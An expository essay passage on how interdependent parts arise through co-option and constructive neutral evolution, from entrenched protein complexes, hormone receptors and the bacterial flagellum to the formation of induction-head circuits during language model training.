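Hydrophobic amino acids, which repel water, can make a protein unstable or cause it to clump when they are on an exposed surface. They are harmless where two copies of the protein touch, because water does not reach that surface. Mutation constantly produces these amino acids, and selection removes them only from exposed surfaces, so they accumulate where the copies meet. Eventually a copy without its partner becomes unstable or clumps in water.

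Hochberg's team reconstructed ancestral steroid hormone receptors, proteins that switch genes on in response to hormones. One ancient receptor formed pairs, but pairing did not detectably contribute to its function. Exposing the paired surface, however, made the protein less stable and caused it to aggregate. The surface has lasted for hundreds of millions of years. The Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020) likens the process to a ratchet that prevents a return to earlier states. The team also examined hundreds of families of protein complexes and found signs of long-term hydrophobic entrenchment in most of them. In UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, Hochberg concluded that cells have probably built up a massive stock of entrenched complexes, many of which never did anything useful.

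A later analysis, *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes*, supports much of this. It concludes that grouping probably contributes nothing to the biochemical function of a significant fraction of such proteins. But mutation alone doesn't explain which amino acids appear at the contact surfaces. Cysteine, for example, is much rarer there than mutation would make it, which suggests that selection removes it because it can form unwanted bonds.

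The same analysis found that most of the larger contact surfaces are conserved to some degree. The share is 74.3 percent where the protein's binding site lies within one copy and 93.4 percent where it spans several. Conservation alone does not show that a group is useful, because selection would also preserve a useless pairing if separation had become harmful.

Entrenchment can happen within a single protein too. Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, found that later mutations kept a hormone receptor from returning to its ancestral function. Reversing only the mutations that had changed the function produced a receptor that did not work.

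### Breaking both copies of an enzyme

The ring study reconstructed one history, whereas Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024), in *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, measured how many such routes are available to a single protein. They used Fcy1, a yeast enzyme that converts cytosine into uracil and works as a pair of identical copies. A working enzyme makes the drug 5-FC toxic to the cell, so the drug selects for broken versions. A cell whose only source of uracil is cytosine needs a working enzyme to grow.

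The researchers made a library of single amino acid changes and used the drug to enrich it for broken enzymes. They then mated the yeast, so that each cell carried two broken genes, and looked for cells that could grow on cytosine. They found 207 different pairs of genes that worked together although each gene failed alone, and one mutation in each copy was enough to produce this dependence.

Crystal structures of one pair showed how two defective copies can form a working enzyme. The paired enzyme has two active sites, where the chemical reaction happens. A mutation called E64V disables the site in its own copy, while M100W blocks the site in the partner. In a mixed pair, both defects affect the same site, so the other works normally. The mutations had to be in separate copies, as none of the 23 combinations the researchers tried within a single gene restored growth.

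Whether the change would be neutral depended on the conditions. The researchers tested 34 pairs, and yeast carrying 6 of them grew indistinguishably from yeast with a single normal gene. With 50 percent more cytosine, the number rose to 17. The enzyme's activity was below normal in the test tube, but a cell can often tolerate that if another reaction limits its growth.

Chou, Houghton and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition*, call the mixed pair a point of no return, because losing either gene leaves only an inactive enzyme. They also note that the Fcy1 gene has duplicated several times in the history of yeasts, yet no known yeast has come to depend on a mixed pair. Mixed pairs may have disadvantages that don't show up in laboratory experiments.

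Alternatively, one copy may usually decay before the two become dependent on each other. The 2025 experiment *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* followed bacteria with one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. Bacteria with two copies tolerated more mutations, but harmful mutations rapidly inactivated one of the copies. Mutual dependence does arise in nature, though. *Duplicated genes may reduce resilience in yeast*, by Kwon, describes a genetic study in which some duplicated yeast genes failed when their partner was lost.

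### Was the change in the ring really neutral?

None of these experiments can establish that the ring itself evolved neutrally. In a population of ten million, drift outweighs selection only when a mutation's effect on fitness is well below 1/(2*N*), or one part in twenty million, and no growth test could detect an effect that small. Nobody knows how large the fungal populations of 800 million years ago were, or what conditions they lived in.

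The growth scores weakly suggest that specialisation was an advantage. V15F raised the score in yeast without Vma11 from 2 to 4, and both specialised descendants did better at their remaining job than Anc.3-11. Selection might have favoured a copy that fitted one position better. But the test cells were modern yeast, whose other proteins have had 800 million years to adjust to the specialised copies, so the ancestor may have been at a disadvantage it did not have in its own time. Finnigan and colleagues accept that specialisation may have increased fitness, but they found no evidence that Vma11 had gained a new function.

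Their main reply is that a few simple, damaging mutations are sufficient to explain the extra part. This is enough to address the puzzle of interlocking parts, because if selection did favour one of the steps, the route was easier than in the neutral account. The uncertainty about selection matters more for the claim that the third protein brought no benefit.

Some biologists, including Eugene Koonin, would treat constructive neutral evolution as the null hypothesis, so that anyone who proposes an advantage has to demonstrate it. This helps prevent biologists from inventing a purpose for every complicated structure, but it does not show that a particular structure evolved neutrally. Chou and colleagues recommend judging each case separately.

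Haemoglobin shows why. Its ancestor was a pair of identical proteins, and the modern molecule is made of four proteins. *Symmetry facilitated the evolution of heterospecificity and high order stoichiometry* (2025) found that a single hydrophobic substitution could make the ancestral pairs join into groups of four. The mutation was as simple as those in the ring, but Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note that the group of four immediately had useful new properties, including cooperation between its chains. They consider the earlier step, from single proteins to pairs, possibly neutral.

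*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identified at least eight other duplications that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11. This repetition is expected if common mutations easily lead to the same result, but biologists also regard repeated evolution as a sign of selection, so it does not settle whether selection favored the split.

Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe the theory as largely verbal, without a mathematical model to predict how often the process occurs. They also consider most of the proposed examples speculative, and ask whether maintaining spare capacity reduces an organism's fitness.

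The experiments on the ring also start from a working pump. Vma16 and the ancestor of Vma3 and Vma11 came from an older duplication, so a similar process may have turned a ring of one kind of protein into a ring of two. That process cannot explain where the first proton-pumping ring came from.

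## Hormone receptors and the bacterial flagellum: parts with an earlier use

Vma11 became necessary in a ring that was already pumping protons. Other pairs of parts seem to have had no working version to start from, because each part looks useless without the other. A hormone has no effect unless a cell has a receptor for it, and the receptor has nothing to detect until the hormone exists. In *Using ancestral gene resurrection to unravel the evolution of protein function*, Thornton and Bridgham (2006) ask how selection could have favoured either one alone. They consider it unlikely that mutation produced both at once.

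In a 2006 paper in *Science*, Jamie Bridgham, Sean Carroll and Joseph Thornton presented evidence that one hormone and its receptor came to work together through co-option, in which an existing part takes on a new function. The hormone is aldosterone, a steroid that controls the balance of salts in the body, and its partner is the mineralocorticoid receptor (MR). The closest relative of MR is the glucocorticoid receptor (GR), which responds to the hormone cortisol and helps to regulate metabolism, immunity and the stress response.

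Both receptors work the same way. The hormone diffuses into the cell and binds to the receptor, which changes shape, pairs with a second copy of itself and enters the nucleus. There it attaches to particular stretches of DNA and attracts other proteins that make nearby genes more active.

### A receptor older than its hormone

Biologists have detected aldosterone only in tetrapods, the group that includes amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They had long assumed that the mineralocorticoid receptor's (MR) response to aldosterone was new, and that the glucocorticoid receptor (GR), which is insensitive to aldosterone in most vertebrates, had kept the ancestral function. To test this, researchers reconstructed the ancestral corticoid receptor (AncCR), the protein from which both receptors descend.

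They used the method that Finnigan's team later applied to the fungal ring. Most of the known sequences came from bony fish and tetrapods, so they also isolated receptor genes from a lamprey, a hagfish and a skate. The two jawless fish had a single receptor, while the skate had both MR and GR. The gene therefore duplicated after the jawless fish branched off but before sharks and rays did, which dates AncCR to about 450 to 470 million years ago. The researchers reconstructed the part of the protein that binds the hormone, a stretch of 232 amino acids. The amino acids they chose had an average probability of 94 percent.

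They then put the gene into hamster cells that have no steroid receptors of their own, together with a test gene for an enzyme that produces light. AncCR raised the activity of the test gene 20-fold at an aldosterone concentration below one nanomolar. It also responded to low doses of 11-deoxycorticosterone (DOC) and, somewhat less sensitively, to cortisol.

The ancestral receptor could therefore detect aldosterone long before any animal is known to have made it. National Geographic's *The Blind Locksmith* puts the gap at about 50 million years. DOC may explain this early ability. All vertebrates have DOC, and its structure is similar to aldosterone's. Among the receptors that Thornton and Bridgham compared, sensitivity to DOC accounted for 85 percent of the variation in sensitivity to aldosterone. If selection kept the receptor sensitive to DOC, the receptor would probably have responded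 to aldosterone as a side effect.

Making the hormone aldosterone also required only a modest change. Vertebrates make steroid hormones from cholesterol in a series of steps, each of which needs an enzyme. In tetrapods, an enzyme that already carried out some of these steps also became able to convert the hormone corticosterone into aldosterone. The first animals with this version of the enzyme already had a receptor that could detect aldosterone.

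MR also still responds to cortisol. Most tissues that use MR contain another enzyme that removes cortisol, which leaves aldosterone as the main signal. The present match between hormone and receptor therefore depends partly on this enzyme.

The reconstruction could contain errors, but living animals support the same conclusion. The lamprey and hagfish receptors and both skate receptors respond to aldosterone, although none of these animals is known to make it. If AncCR had not responded to aldosterone, several lineages would have to have evolved the response independently, without having the hormone. *Novel Evolution of Mineralocorticoid Receptor in Humans* (2024) also reports that aldosterone activates the lamprey receptor.

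Sharks and rays provide a second example. They have a hormone of their own, 1α-hydroxycorticosterone. Carroll, Bridgham and Thornton (2008) concluded in *Evolution of Hormone Signaling in Elasmobranchs by Exploitation of Promiscuous Receptors* that it too came to act through older receptors that responded to several hormones.

It is less clear how the first steroid hormone acquired its receptor. In an earlier model, the original receptor detected oestradiol, the last product of the chain of steroid reactions, and duplicates of that receptor later came to detect the intermediate products. *An amphioxus orthologue of the estrogen receptor that does not bind estradiol* presents evidence against this model. Amphioxus is a small marine relative of the vertebrates, and its oestrogen receptor does not bind oestradiol. The ancestral receptor probably did not either. If so, the receptor came to bind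 oestradiol later, and its original hormone remains unknown.

### Two substitutions and their order

GR, by contrast, lost its response to aldosterone but kept its response to cortisol. Bridgham, Carroll and Thornton tested two amino acid changes in AncCR. S106P replaces serine with proline at position 106, and L111Q replaces leucine with glutamine at position 111.

L111Q alone almost abolished the response to all three hormones. S106P alone reduced sensitivity to aldosterone and cortisol but left a strong response to DOC at higher doses. Adding L111Q to a receptor that already had S106P further reduced the response to aldosterone but increased the response to cortisol, as Zimmer (2006) explains in *The Final Adventures of the Blind Locksmith*. The receptor with both mutations resembled a modern GR. The mouse GR, for example, responds to aldosterone only above 100 nanomolar, according to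 *Evolution of ligand specificity in vertebrate corticosteroid receptors*.

The order matters for the same reason as in Orr's example of parts A and B. If L111Q had come first, the receptor would have stopped working, whereas a receptor with only S106P still responds to a hormone. The mutations' effect also depends on the rest of the protein. *Collective Dynamics Differentiates Functional Divergence in Protein Evolution* notes that swapping the same two amino acids between the modern human receptors produced proteins that bound nothing. Comparing only modern proteins could therefore have wrongly suggested that no workable route existed.

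Behe argued that even the good route would have failed because selection should have removed S106P. By his reading, the mutation reduced the receptor's ability to bind DOC and cortisol by about 99 percent and aldosterone by 99.9 percent. Zimmer replied that the receptor still responded at higher hormone concentrations, which are normal for many receptors in living animals, and that the fish also had MR.

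Later measurements support Zimmer. Carroll, Ortlund and Thornton (2011), in *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function in the Ancestral Glucocorticoid Receptor*, reconstructed AncGR1, the GR of the last common ancestor of sharks and bony vertebrates. AncGR1 responded to the same hormones as AncCR but needed doses 25 to 530 times as high. GR therefore first became less sensitive to all these hormones, and its preference for cortisol evolved later, in bony vertebrates.

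The team traced most of the lost sensitivity to three substitutions, which they introduced into AncCR. The table gives the concentration of DOC that produced half the maximum response, so a higher number means a less sensitive receptor.

| Receptor | DOC needed (nanomolar) | Multiple of AncCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AncCR | 0.013 | 1 |
| AncCR with C71S | 0.020 | 1.5 |
| AncCR with R116H | 1.5 | 114 |
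| AncCR with V43A | 3.6 | 267 |
| AncCR with V43A and R116H | 382 | 28,314 |
| AncCR with all three | 4.1 | 304 |
| AncGR1 | 7.2 | 532 |

C71S had almost no effect alone, but it prevented most of the damage from the other two substitutions. Carroll and colleagues call it a permissive substitution and think it probably came first. It could have spread by drift, since it made little difference by itself. Once the other two were in place, reversing C71S would have made the receptor about 93 times less sensitive. Later changes had made an optional one important, as Muller expected, though here the parts are amino acids within a single protein.

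Living sharks show that an animal can use such an insensitive receptor. Most of the shark and ray GRs the team tested needed 10 to 1,000 nanomolar of DOC or corticosterone, although the GR of one stingray did not respond to any hormone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that low sensitivity may be useful, because GR could respond to the high hormone levels that occur under stress while MR regulated salt balance at lower levels.

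The 2011 results also qualify the original 2006 experiment, which tested S106P and L111Q in AncCR, because the receptor had already changed by the time these mutations occurred. *Crystal Structure of an Ancient Protein* (2007) reported that the switch to cortisol required additional mutations, some of them permissive. The 2006 experiment therefore showed that the order of the two mutations could determine whether the receptor worked, but it did not reproduce every historical step. Behe was also right that nobody had measured how the intermediates affected the fitness of ancient fish.

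### Is a hormone and its receptor too simple?

Behe's main objection was that the hormone-receptor pair did not count as irreducibly complex. He said that the systems in his book contained multiple active proteins, whereas this one was a single protein and the molecule that binds to it. He also said that the pair does nothing by itself because it is only part of a larger system (quoted in Zimmer 2006, *The Blind Locksmith Continued*). He told the *New York Times* that the results were "piddling" and that a system needed at least three parts to qualify (Chang 2006, *Study, in a First, Explains Evolution's Molecular Advance*).

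Zimmer checked these requirements against the definition in *Darwin's Black Box*. The definition refers to parts, which need not be proteins, and sets no minimum of three. But it includes the word "several", which few people would use for two.

Thornton told the *Times* that a hormone and its receptor were "an elegant exemplar" of the systems people had called irreducibly complex. He also said, in an interview for Choi's *Affirming evolution of complex systems*, that the work exposed "a fundamental logical flaw" in the argument. The flaw is to assume that parts which depend on each other now always did. This objection holds for any number of parts, since a receptor without its hormone poses the same puzzle as one piece of a larger machine. But Draper's point about the ear applies here too, because an example with so few parts does not answer Behe's claim about probability.

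In *The Lamest Attempt Yet to Answer the Challenge Irreducible Complexity Poses*, Behe also complained that the experiment had merely weakened an ability the protein already had. That fairly describes what happened to GR, but not to MR, which gained a new hormone while its own function changed little. Both histories start with the rest of the signalling system already in place, including the receptor's ability to bind DNA and the proteins it attracts there. The study explains how a new hormone joined that system, but not how the system itself arose.

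The dispute resumed in 2009 over the epistatic ratchet that keeps GR from returning to its ancestral function. Behe took this as evidence that evolution cannot produce adaptations that need more than one mutation. Thornton replied in a letter that Zimmer (2009) printed in *The Blind Locksmith Continued*. He wrote that drift can spread harmless permissive mutations, after which another mutation can bring a benefit that selection preserves. GR could even regain its ancestral function if the later, obstructing mutations reversed first, and in some orders those reversals were harmless. Selection alone would be unlikely to produce those reversals, but an animal that needed the old function again could evolve it through different mutations.

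A 2014 paper from Thornton's laboratory found that suitable permissive mutations are rare. They have to stabilise particular parts of the protein, preserve the balance between its different shapes, and be compatible with both the old and the new structure. The abstract, reproduced on the biochemistry and evolution blog Sandwalk (2014), concludes that the evolution of GR depended strongly on improbable events. Behe again read this as a limit on Darwinian evolution. The result does make the same history unlikely to happen twice. But it does not show that nothing useful would have evolved instead, because the experiment did not count how many other proteins and routes could have worked.

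### The flagellum and its relatives

The flagellum has far more parts than a hormone and its receptor, and nobody has reconstructed its ancestor the way Thornton's group reconstructed AncCR. The evidence for its history comes from comparing it with other bacterial machines.

A flagellum consists of a long filament outside the cell, a hook, a rod and a rotary motor in the membrane. The bacterium builds the outer parts by exporting proteins through a hollow tube to the growing tip. Some bacteria use a similar export system in an injectisome, a needle-like structure that delivers proteins into a host's cells, often to infect the host. Biologists call both export systems type III secretion systems.

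The resemblance extends to individual proteins. According to *Rooting the tree of life by transition analyses*, the flagellum's export machinery is made up of eight proteins, seven of which also occur in the injectisome. The eighth may be optional, since some flagella appear to lack it. *The Non-Flagellar Type III Secretion System Evolved from the Bacterial Flagellum* (Abby and Rocha, 2012) counts 13 proteins that are found in all or nearly all injectisomes. Nine have clear relatives in the flagellum, and two more have counterparts there with a similar structure and function.

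Some flagellar proteins have relatives with functions other than export. One flagellar protein breaks down ATP, the cell's energy-carrying molecule, and belongs to the same family as the catalytic part of the V-ATPase, the proton pump described in the previous section. Another, FliH, is related to part of the stalk in these pumps. In *Bacterial flagellar diversity and evolution*, Snyder, Loman and colleagues describe structural evidence that FliG, part of the motor, shares ancestry with a protein that transports magnesium.

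Intelligent design proponents presented the flagellum as their leading example at the 2005 Dover trial, an American court case about teaching the idea in schools. Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke responded in 2006 with a review of the evidence that flagella evolved. They argued that a model of this evolution required no great conceptual leaps, and discussed experiments that could test it. NCSE's *Pallen and Matzke in Nature Reviews Microbiology* summarises the review. Matzke had already proposed a detailed series of gradual steps towards the flagellum in an essay on TalkDesign, a website that answers intelligent design arguments.

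Related proteins are good evidence that many parts of the flagellum did not arise from scratch for use in a flagellum, but they do not by themselves establish which machine came first, in what order the parts came together, or what each intermediate could do. The similarity between the flagellum and the injectisome fits three histories equally well: the flagellum came from the injectisome, the injectisome from the flagellum, or both from an older system. Snyder and colleagues also warn that the distribution of flagellar genes among bacteria does not support a simple model of early flagellar evolution.

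### Which machine came first?

The injectisome looks like a natural precursor of the flagellum because it does a useful job with fewer kinds of parts. Abby and Rocha tested this by searching 1,385 genomes and found 699 flagella and 222 other type III secretion systems.

A family tree of these systems alone doesn't show which branch is oldest, so biologists add a more distant relative and see where it joins the tree. Of the proteins that flagella and injectisomes clearly share, only the one that breaks down ATP has close enough relatives elsewhere to use. When Abby and Rocha added those relatives, the tree's root fell among the flagella, and all the injectisomes formed one later branch.

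The researchers checked the result by resampling positions in the protein sequences and building 1,000 trees. The flagellum came first in 84 percent of those trees, and in more than 72 percent when they used a larger set of sequences. This is substantial support, though it comes from one protein and 296 informative positions.

Two other findings support the same conclusion. Abby and Rocha found injectisomes in only three groups of bacteria, while flagella occur in many more, including some groups that have no outer membrane. Injectisomes also need proteins called secretins, which form a channel through the outer membrane. The family tree of secretins indicates that injectisomes acquired them at least three separate times, from different machines. The last common ancestor of injectisomes therefore probably had no secretin and could not yet inject proteins into a host.

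Later reviews, including *The Ecological Role of Type Three Secretion Systems* (2017), have accepted this direction. *Secretion systems shaping host–pathogen interactions in Burkholderia species* (2026) states only that the two machines share an ancestry.

If the flagellum came first, the modern injectisome is not a surviving stage in its evolution. An older export system may have preceded the flagellum, but this is a hypothesis. The injectisome remains relevant to Behe's argument because it shows that a machine can lose the parts needed for swimming and still have a use, so a partial flagellum need not be useless.

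Existing flagella support this too. Some bacteria use them to export proteins that help cause disease. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects and cannot swim, keeps only the base of the flagellum, which may secrete proteins. Flagella can also export proteins that normally pass through an injectisome. A bacterium that lost its filament could therefore have kept exporting proteins while the remaining structure changed function.

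A group of soil bacteria, the Myxococcales, may preserve something close to an intermediate stage. Their version lacks proteins essential for swimming, as well as a secretin and the main protein of the needle. Its genes have kept their sequence and order across species that diverged long ago, which suggests that selection maintains them and that the system is not a decaying injectisome. Nobody knows what it does, but Abby and Rocha suggest that it moves proteins across a membrane or builds some structure outside it.

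The secretins show how a co-opted part can come to depend on the one it replaces. In *Rhizobium* and its relatives, the injectisome first had an ordinary secretin and then acquired a second one from a different machine. The original lost the section that forms the channel but kept the end that attaches to the rest of the injectisome. The second secretin lacks that end, and Abby and Rocha propose that the remnant of the original connects it to the injectisome. If they are right, the channel now needs two proteins instead of one.

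## Induction heads in language models and the drop in loss

Checkpoints saved during training show how an induction circuit forms, a record that biologists lack for the flagellum. The circuit has two components, both attention heads, and helps a model continue text that repeats itself. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability that B comes next.

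### The circuit on a short sequence

Take the text "red fox saw red", with one token per word. The circuit predicts "fox", because "fox" followed "red" the first time.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which writes a record of the preceding token into each position. For example, it adds a record of "red" to the residual stream at position 2. The head in the later layer is the induction head. Its query at position 4 encodes the current token, "red", and its keys encode the previous-token head's records.

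| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Does the record match the query "red"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | red | (none) | No |
| 2 | fox | red | Yes |
| 3 | saw | fox | No |
| 4 | red | saw | No |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2. It copies the token there, "fox", into position 4, which raises the probability that "fox" comes next. Position 1 contains "red" but does not match, because the head compares the current token with the records, not with the tokens themselves.

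Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, write an idealised induction head as a formula:

output = Σ wₛ xₛ, with wₛ proportional to exp(cᵀ W xₛ₋₁)

Here *c* is the vector for the current token, xₛ is the vector for the token at position *s*, and the weights wₛ add up to one. The weight on a position depends on the token before it, xₛ₋₁, while the head copies the token itself, xₛ. The matrix *W* determines how strict the match is. If "red" has occurred three times, followed twice by "fox" and once by "wine", a strict head gives "fox" twice the weight of "wine" in its prediction.

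*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can give some weight to similar contexts as well as identical ones. This helps when exact repeats are rare and resembles the smoothing that older statistical language models applied to their counts.

A single ordinary head cannot do this, because it calculates each attention score from the contents of only two positions, the current one and the one it might attend to. Without an earlier head, position 2 contains no trace of "red". One layer is enough only if the network is exponentially wider, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. The language model GPT-2 seems to have a second version of the circuit, which also needs two heads. In that version, the earlier head finds the previous "red" and copies its position, and the induction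 head attends to the position after it.

### What each head can do without the other

The induction head cannot find position 2 without the previous-token head, and if the induction head is missing, the record of "red" at position 2 has no effect on the prediction at position 4. Neither head alone lowers the loss in this way, so the circuit passes Behe's 1996 test and seems hard for gradient descent to build.

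But each head can lower the loss in other ways. The token before the current one is often informative by itself. For example, the likely next token after "York" depends on whether the token before it was "New". Wang and colleagues point out that a first layer that can support induction already supplies what the network needs to predict from the last two tokens.

An induction head finds a position in the text and copies the token there. Copying probably helps a little even when the head chooses positions almost at random, because words that have appeared in a text tend to appear again. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) tested the order of learning in a small network by freezing some of its weights for the first 300 steps. The output matrix, which does the copying, learned the right associations even while attention was still random. The query and key matrices, which do the matching, could not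 learn until the output matrix had. Copying alone did not give good accuracy, but once the network could copy, more accurate matching could improve its predictions.

The researchers controlled which weights could change, so this is causal evidence about the order, though only for a small network on an artificial task.

### A bump in the loss

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the first detailed account of how the circuit forms. The researchers analysed 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They studied in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the prompt to do a task without any change to its weights. They measured it broadly, as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

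The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 early in training and rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, a period that covered only 1 or 2 percent of training for the large models. The gap then stayed roughly constant, and it was about the same in small and large models. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

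Induction heads appeared in the same window. The researchers identified them by giving each model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Because the tokens were random, the model could not predict them from memorised phrases. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

The overall loss also showed a small bump, the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily. Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change, by which they mean a rapid drop in loss, or rise in an ability, after a plateau, without implying a discontinuity. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed neither the bump nor much in-context learning.

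In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model was much better after the window at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. But it was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

All this evidence is correlational, so something else could have changed in the same window and improved in-context learning. The researchers trained each model only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. They also saved the largest models only at each doubling of the number of steps. They saved one copy at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so the evidence that the change was abrupt comes mainly from the small models, which they saved 200 times each.

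### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues obtained causal evidence by removing attention heads one at a time from models of up to six layers, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. In the models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They considered the result for small models with MLPs only suggestive, and they did no ablations on the large models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rests on correlation. Researchers separately dispute whether the claim holds for few-shot learning, where the prompt contains worked examples of a task.

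The ablations also provide little evidence about how the two heads depend on each other. In the version they mainly report, the researchers removed a head's output but left later heads' attention patterns unchanged. If they removed a previous-token head this way, the induction head would still attend to the right position.

In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described more direct tests of the two heads. The experiments replaced each head's attention in two-layer models with an idealised pattern. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous position recovered 99 percent of the performance lost when the head is ablated. For the induction head, the simple matching rule recovered about 65 percent, and adding matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75 percent. The textbook description is therefore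 nearly complete for the first head but omits part of what the second does.

### Supplying the first part by design

As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a finished model does not show that the formation of the circuit caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that the network no longer needed a previous-token head. They called the change a smeared key. Each head's key at position *j* became a mixture of the usual key there and the key at the position before:

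k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Training adjusts a number α for each head, and the function σ turns α into a mixing share between 0 and 1. In "red fox saw red", the key at position 2 can now contain "red" from the start, so one head can do both the matching and the copying.

One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. Two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues write that this was also true of larger models, but they present results only for one and two layers.

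The smeared-key experiment is the study's best evidence that the missing first part had delayed the ability. The evidence is causal because the researchers changed the architecture and the time at which the ability appeared changed too. But smeared keys make the previous token available to every head, so other mechanisms could also have benefited. The experiment also shows that the interlocking depends on the architecture, since the same function no longer needs two heads when keys are smeared.

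### What models learn first

Before the circuit forms, models rely on simpler regularities. The simplest way to lower the loss is to predict common tokens at every position. Learning which tokens tend to follow which, such as a surname after "Mrs", lowers it further and requires no attention, because the prediction depends only on the current token. Barez and colleagues say that networks trained with SGD generally learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones.

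*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) followed these stages in a small language model. Over the first 900 training steps, the model's predictions moved closer to those based on token-pair frequencies alone. It then learned common phrases of three or more tokens. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the full order as token pairs, longer patterns (some with gaps), previous-token heads and induction heads, followed by a fifth stage whose main change nobody has identified.

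Research on Pythia, a family of open models, is consistent with previous-token heads forming before induction heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters and identified when each kind of head formed. In every model, the period they analysed for previous-token heads ended before the period for induction heads, by 800 steps in the smallest model and by 100 in the others.

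### Does the early stage help to build the circuit?

The best sign that an earlier stage contributes to a later one comes from the phrase-learning stage. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reports that during this stage, the two kinds of heads that later formed the induction circuit were already starting to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream. Some first-layer heads had also begun to attend more to the previous token. Predicting a three-token phrase requires the previous token, so these heads may have served that purpose before induction made use of them, which would be co-option. But this is an observation, and an earlier stage can come first simply because it is easier to learn. Nobody prevented the phrase-learning to see whether the circuit would still form.

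Experiments on artificial data show that the circuit can form without the token-pair stage. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained transformers on sequences built from a small set of symbols. The probabilities of one symbol following another changed from one sequence to the next, so the networks had no fixed table of pairs to memorise, but induction heads still formed. The networks usually went through a different simple stage first, predicting the symbols that had been most common in the current sequence. They skipped that stage when those counts were uninformative.

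Learning an easier task can even delay the circuit. Wang and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had to learn induction while also learning to copy the token two places before the current one. The network learned the fixed copying first, and progress on induction then stalled for a time proportional to (1 + α)², where α is the weight of the copying task relative to induction. Raising α from 1 to 3 makes the stall four times as long. However, the researchers gave each task its own head in the second layer and trained the first layer separately beforehand, which left little opportunity for learning one task to help with the other.

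Aoyama and colleagues found some evidence for the early stage. They generated artificial texts in which they controlled how often pairs were repeated. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the inserted repeats, the text had no general token-pair pattern to learn. In models trained on this text, they found no induction heads on their main measure, even with very frequent repetition. But other measures showed partial induction behaviour in some of these models, and the change to the data could have hindered the circuit for another reason.

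These results suggest that learning token pairs is not required. If an earlier stage helps in natural text, it is more likely to be the phrase-learning stage, because recording the previous token improves prediction at that stage.

### When the circuit appears

The window that Olsson and colleagues found is not universal. Other models have formed induction heads after as few as 64 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing depends mainly on the batch size *B*, which is the number of text samples in each training step, and the context size *C*, which is the length of each sample in tokens. The number of steps before induction heads appear is approximately

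U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 samples of 1,024 tokens per step, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 128 samples per step, the circuit appears after fewer than half as many steps but almost four times as many tokens. The number of steps therefore matters as well as the amount of text.

Model size made no significant difference to when the circuit formed in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This may not hold for smaller models, because the circuit formed by about step 800 in Chen and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model but took until about step 2,000 in their 14-million-parameter one.

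Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. In a separate experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text and varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. If either was too low, induction heads did not form. Reliability had more than twice the effect of frequency, and at 10 percent reliability, induction heads did not form at any frequency they tried. Because the researchers set both properties themselves, this is causal evidence that the circuit needs text in which the token that followed a word earlier is a good predictor of what will follow it next.

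### Steady influence and an abrupt result

An abrupt change might have a sudden cause, such as a batch of unusually repetitive text. Chen and colleagues tested this by estimating how much each training sample contributed to a chosen head. Their score compares two gradients, one showing how the sample would change the head's weights and the other showing which changes would make the head better at copying from repeated random sequences. It also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

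The samples with the highest scores were full of repetition. They included XML, LaTeX, program code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10 percent of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

The researchers then retrained the models to test these estimates. When they blocked the gradients from at most 10 percent of the samples, chosen for their high influence, induction heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating influential samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. Selecting samples only for similar repeated pairs and triplets of tokens was less effective than using the influence scores. These interventions on realistic text show that particular training data can speed up or delay the circuit's formation.

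Chen and colleagues divided training into intervals of 100 steps and found the influential samples spread evenly among them, not clustered around the moment when the circuit appeared. In the smallest model, they also replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training. All the replacements worked better than random text.

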